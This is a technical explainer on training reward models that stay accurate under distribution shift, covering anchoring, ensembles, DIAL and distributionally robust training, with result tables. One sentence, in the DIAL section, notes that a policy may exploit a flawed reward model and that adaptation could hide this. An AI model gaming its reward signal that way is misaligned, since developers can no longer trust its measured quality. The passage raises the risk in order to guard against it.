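Le and colleagues compared anchoring with simpler ways to limit fine-tuning. The students are all Llama models trained on a weak teacher's labels on HelpSteer3, and the table shows how many points they gained over the teacher.

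| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Averaging the weights with the original model's | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Training fewer parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalising changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every method improved transfer to both new datasets, so limiting fine-tuning itself helps. Anchoring had the best overall results. In best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback, it picked the top answer 2.2 points more often than plain training, averaged over three source datasets.

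The gains are uneven. With Anthropic Helpful as the source, anchoring lowered a Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%. And when a Qwen student went from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, it ended up below its own teacher:

| Qwen model | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 59.4% |
| Student, plain training | 59.4% |
| Student, representation anchoring | 56.8% |
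| Large model trained on HelpSteer3 gold labels | 58.4% |

The 2.6-point shortfall is about as large as the sampling error, but trying other anchoring strengths and layers didn't remove it. Even with perfect HelpSteer3 labels, the large model didn't outperform the small teacher (last row), so the problem was probably a mismatch between the datasets.

Across all the datasets, anchoring removed most of the gap due to weak labels but left the larger gap due to transfer, so it does little to correct for source data that reflect the wrong standard. The experiments used anchoring only on students trained on weak labels, so its effect on a model trained on human labels is still unknown.

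Hidden-state regularisation, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the reward model to keep predicting the text of the preferred answers while it learns to score them. This should stop its representations from becoming too specialised. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) used it as a baseline in four transfer tests. Compared with plain training, it lowered average accuracy by about 1 point on new languages, 2 points on informal text and 10 points when the model had only ten labelled examples. On student essays, it raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.51 to 0.56. These tests used a single 2-billion-parameter model, so larger models might benefit more.

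### Ensembles and weight averaging

A developer can train several reward models with different random seeds and average their scores. If each model's error has variance v, and any two models' errors have correlation c, the error of an average over M models has variance:

v × [c + (1 − c) / M]

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the error variance to 68% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 60%. Models trained on the same pairs tend to learn the same shortcuts, such as scoring long answers too highly, and averaging does not remove these shared errors. The spread of the models' scores can still help to flag unfamiliar answers, but it does not reveal mistakes that all the models make.

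Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores, which gives a single model. The models must start from the same pretrained weights, since the parameters of unrelated networks don't correspond to each other. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) cites a finding by Ramé and colleagues that the averaged model does better on unfamiliar data than an ensemble of predictions, but the paper also describes such merging as a heuristic that fails under mild shifts. Averaging is worth trying if a developer already has several training runs and can check the averaged model on target data.

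### Using unlabelled examples from the target

Developers often have many prompts and answers from a new setting, but no judgments of them. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, uses these unlabelled examples. It adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The critic learns to tell the representations of source examples from those of target examples.
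2. The language model learns to make them hard to tell apart, while the reward output learns to rank the labelled source pairs.

If this works, a good Korean answer ends up with a representation like that of a good English one, and so gets a similar score. Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target examples, which is how far, on average, the examples in one set would have to move to match the other. K limits how quickly the score can change as the input changes. The bound assumes that one true reward applies to both sets.

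The table gives average results for four tests. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal posts to informal posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
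| Short arguments to full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap between languages but only about a seventh of the gap on essays. The language test suits the method because the target posts were machine translations that kept their original labels, so the standard was the same across languages by design.

Matching the two sets of examples can also go wrong. Suppose half the source answers are good, but only a tenth of the target answers are, because a weak policy wrote them. To make the two sets look alike, training has to give some bad target answers the same representations as good source answers. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar risk, in which the model matches the wrong categories and still does well on the source data. They also note that training a critic against the language model can be unstable.

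In another experiment, the researchers updated the reward model after every round of policy training, using the policy's latest answers as the target. The policy learned faster to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, and did better on new prompts. But if the policy has begun to exploit the reward model, making its flawed answers resemble the source answers might hide the flaw, so the developer still needs outside checks of quality.

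### Preparing for a limited range of shifts

Distributionally robust training is for developers who don't know the target distribution but expect it to be fairly close to the source. Mandal and colleagues train the reward model to minimise its loss on whichever distribution within a distance ρ of the source data makes that loss highest. They measure distance by total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

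The method gives more weight to the pairs that are hardest for the model. Suppose a batch has ten pairs, each with a weight of 0.1. With ρ at 0.2, the method can move all the weight from the two easiest pairs to the hardest, which then has a weight of 0.3.

Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench:

| ρ | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Overall average |
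|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best overall gain, 0.6 points, is within the variation between training runs. The 4.6-point gain in reasoning is about twice its standard error, and the 2.5-point loss on difficult chat is more than three times its standard error. With ρ at 0.4 or more, the model became much worse, because training it for so many possible shifts kept it from learning the preferences in its data.

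The method's assumption is reasonable when the target is a new mix of familiar cases. For example, if coding questions rise from 10% to 30% of the prompts and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.2. The assumption is unreasonable for a new language. English and Korean prompts don't overlap, so the distance is 1, and reweighting English pairs can't produce Korean ones. The method may also give extra weight to wrong labels, since mislabelled pairs are often the hardest to fit.

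If the developer knows the new mix, it is simpler to reweight the pairs to match it. In the coding example, giving each coding pair a weight of 3 and every other pair a weight of 0.78 reproduces the new proportions.

### When to collect fresh judgments

The right choice depends on what the tests have found:

| Finding | Training choice to try first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording an answer changes its rank | An explicit model | The preferences themselves haven't changed |
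| The model relies on a known shortcut | Pairs that vary only that feature | The edits leave everything else alone |
| A weak model supplied the labels | Representation anchoring | The source and target standards are similar |
| Results vary between training runs | Weight averaging or an ensemble | The models make different mistakes |
| The prompts or answers are new, but the standard is the same | DIAL | There are many unlabelled target examples, with a similar share of good answers |
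| Familiar cases come in new proportions | Reweighting, or robust training if the proportions are unknown | The source data include every kind of case |
| People want something different | Fresh judgments, or a new rubric if they can state the change | The judges represent the people who will use the system |

No training method can learn a new standard from unlabelled examples. Two groups of users could send the same prompts and receive the same answers, yet prefer opposite answers. Their unlabelled data would be identical, so DIAL would produce the same reward model for both. Sun and colleagues note that when people's preferences differ from all those in the training data, correcting a fixed reward model requires new preference data, which is slow and expensive to collect. Their method still needs a few of each person's choices.

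Even when the standard is the same, the developer needs some new judgments to check that a training method has worked. A reasonable plan is to collect 2,000 from the target users, keep 1,000 for testing and use the rest for training. The developer then compares the original reward model, a version trained with the chosen method, and a version fine-tuned on the 1,000 training pairs. If two versions disagree on a fifth of the test pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy is about plus or minus 3 points. If the fine-tuned version is more accurate than the other two by more than that, the developer should spend the remaining budget on labels.
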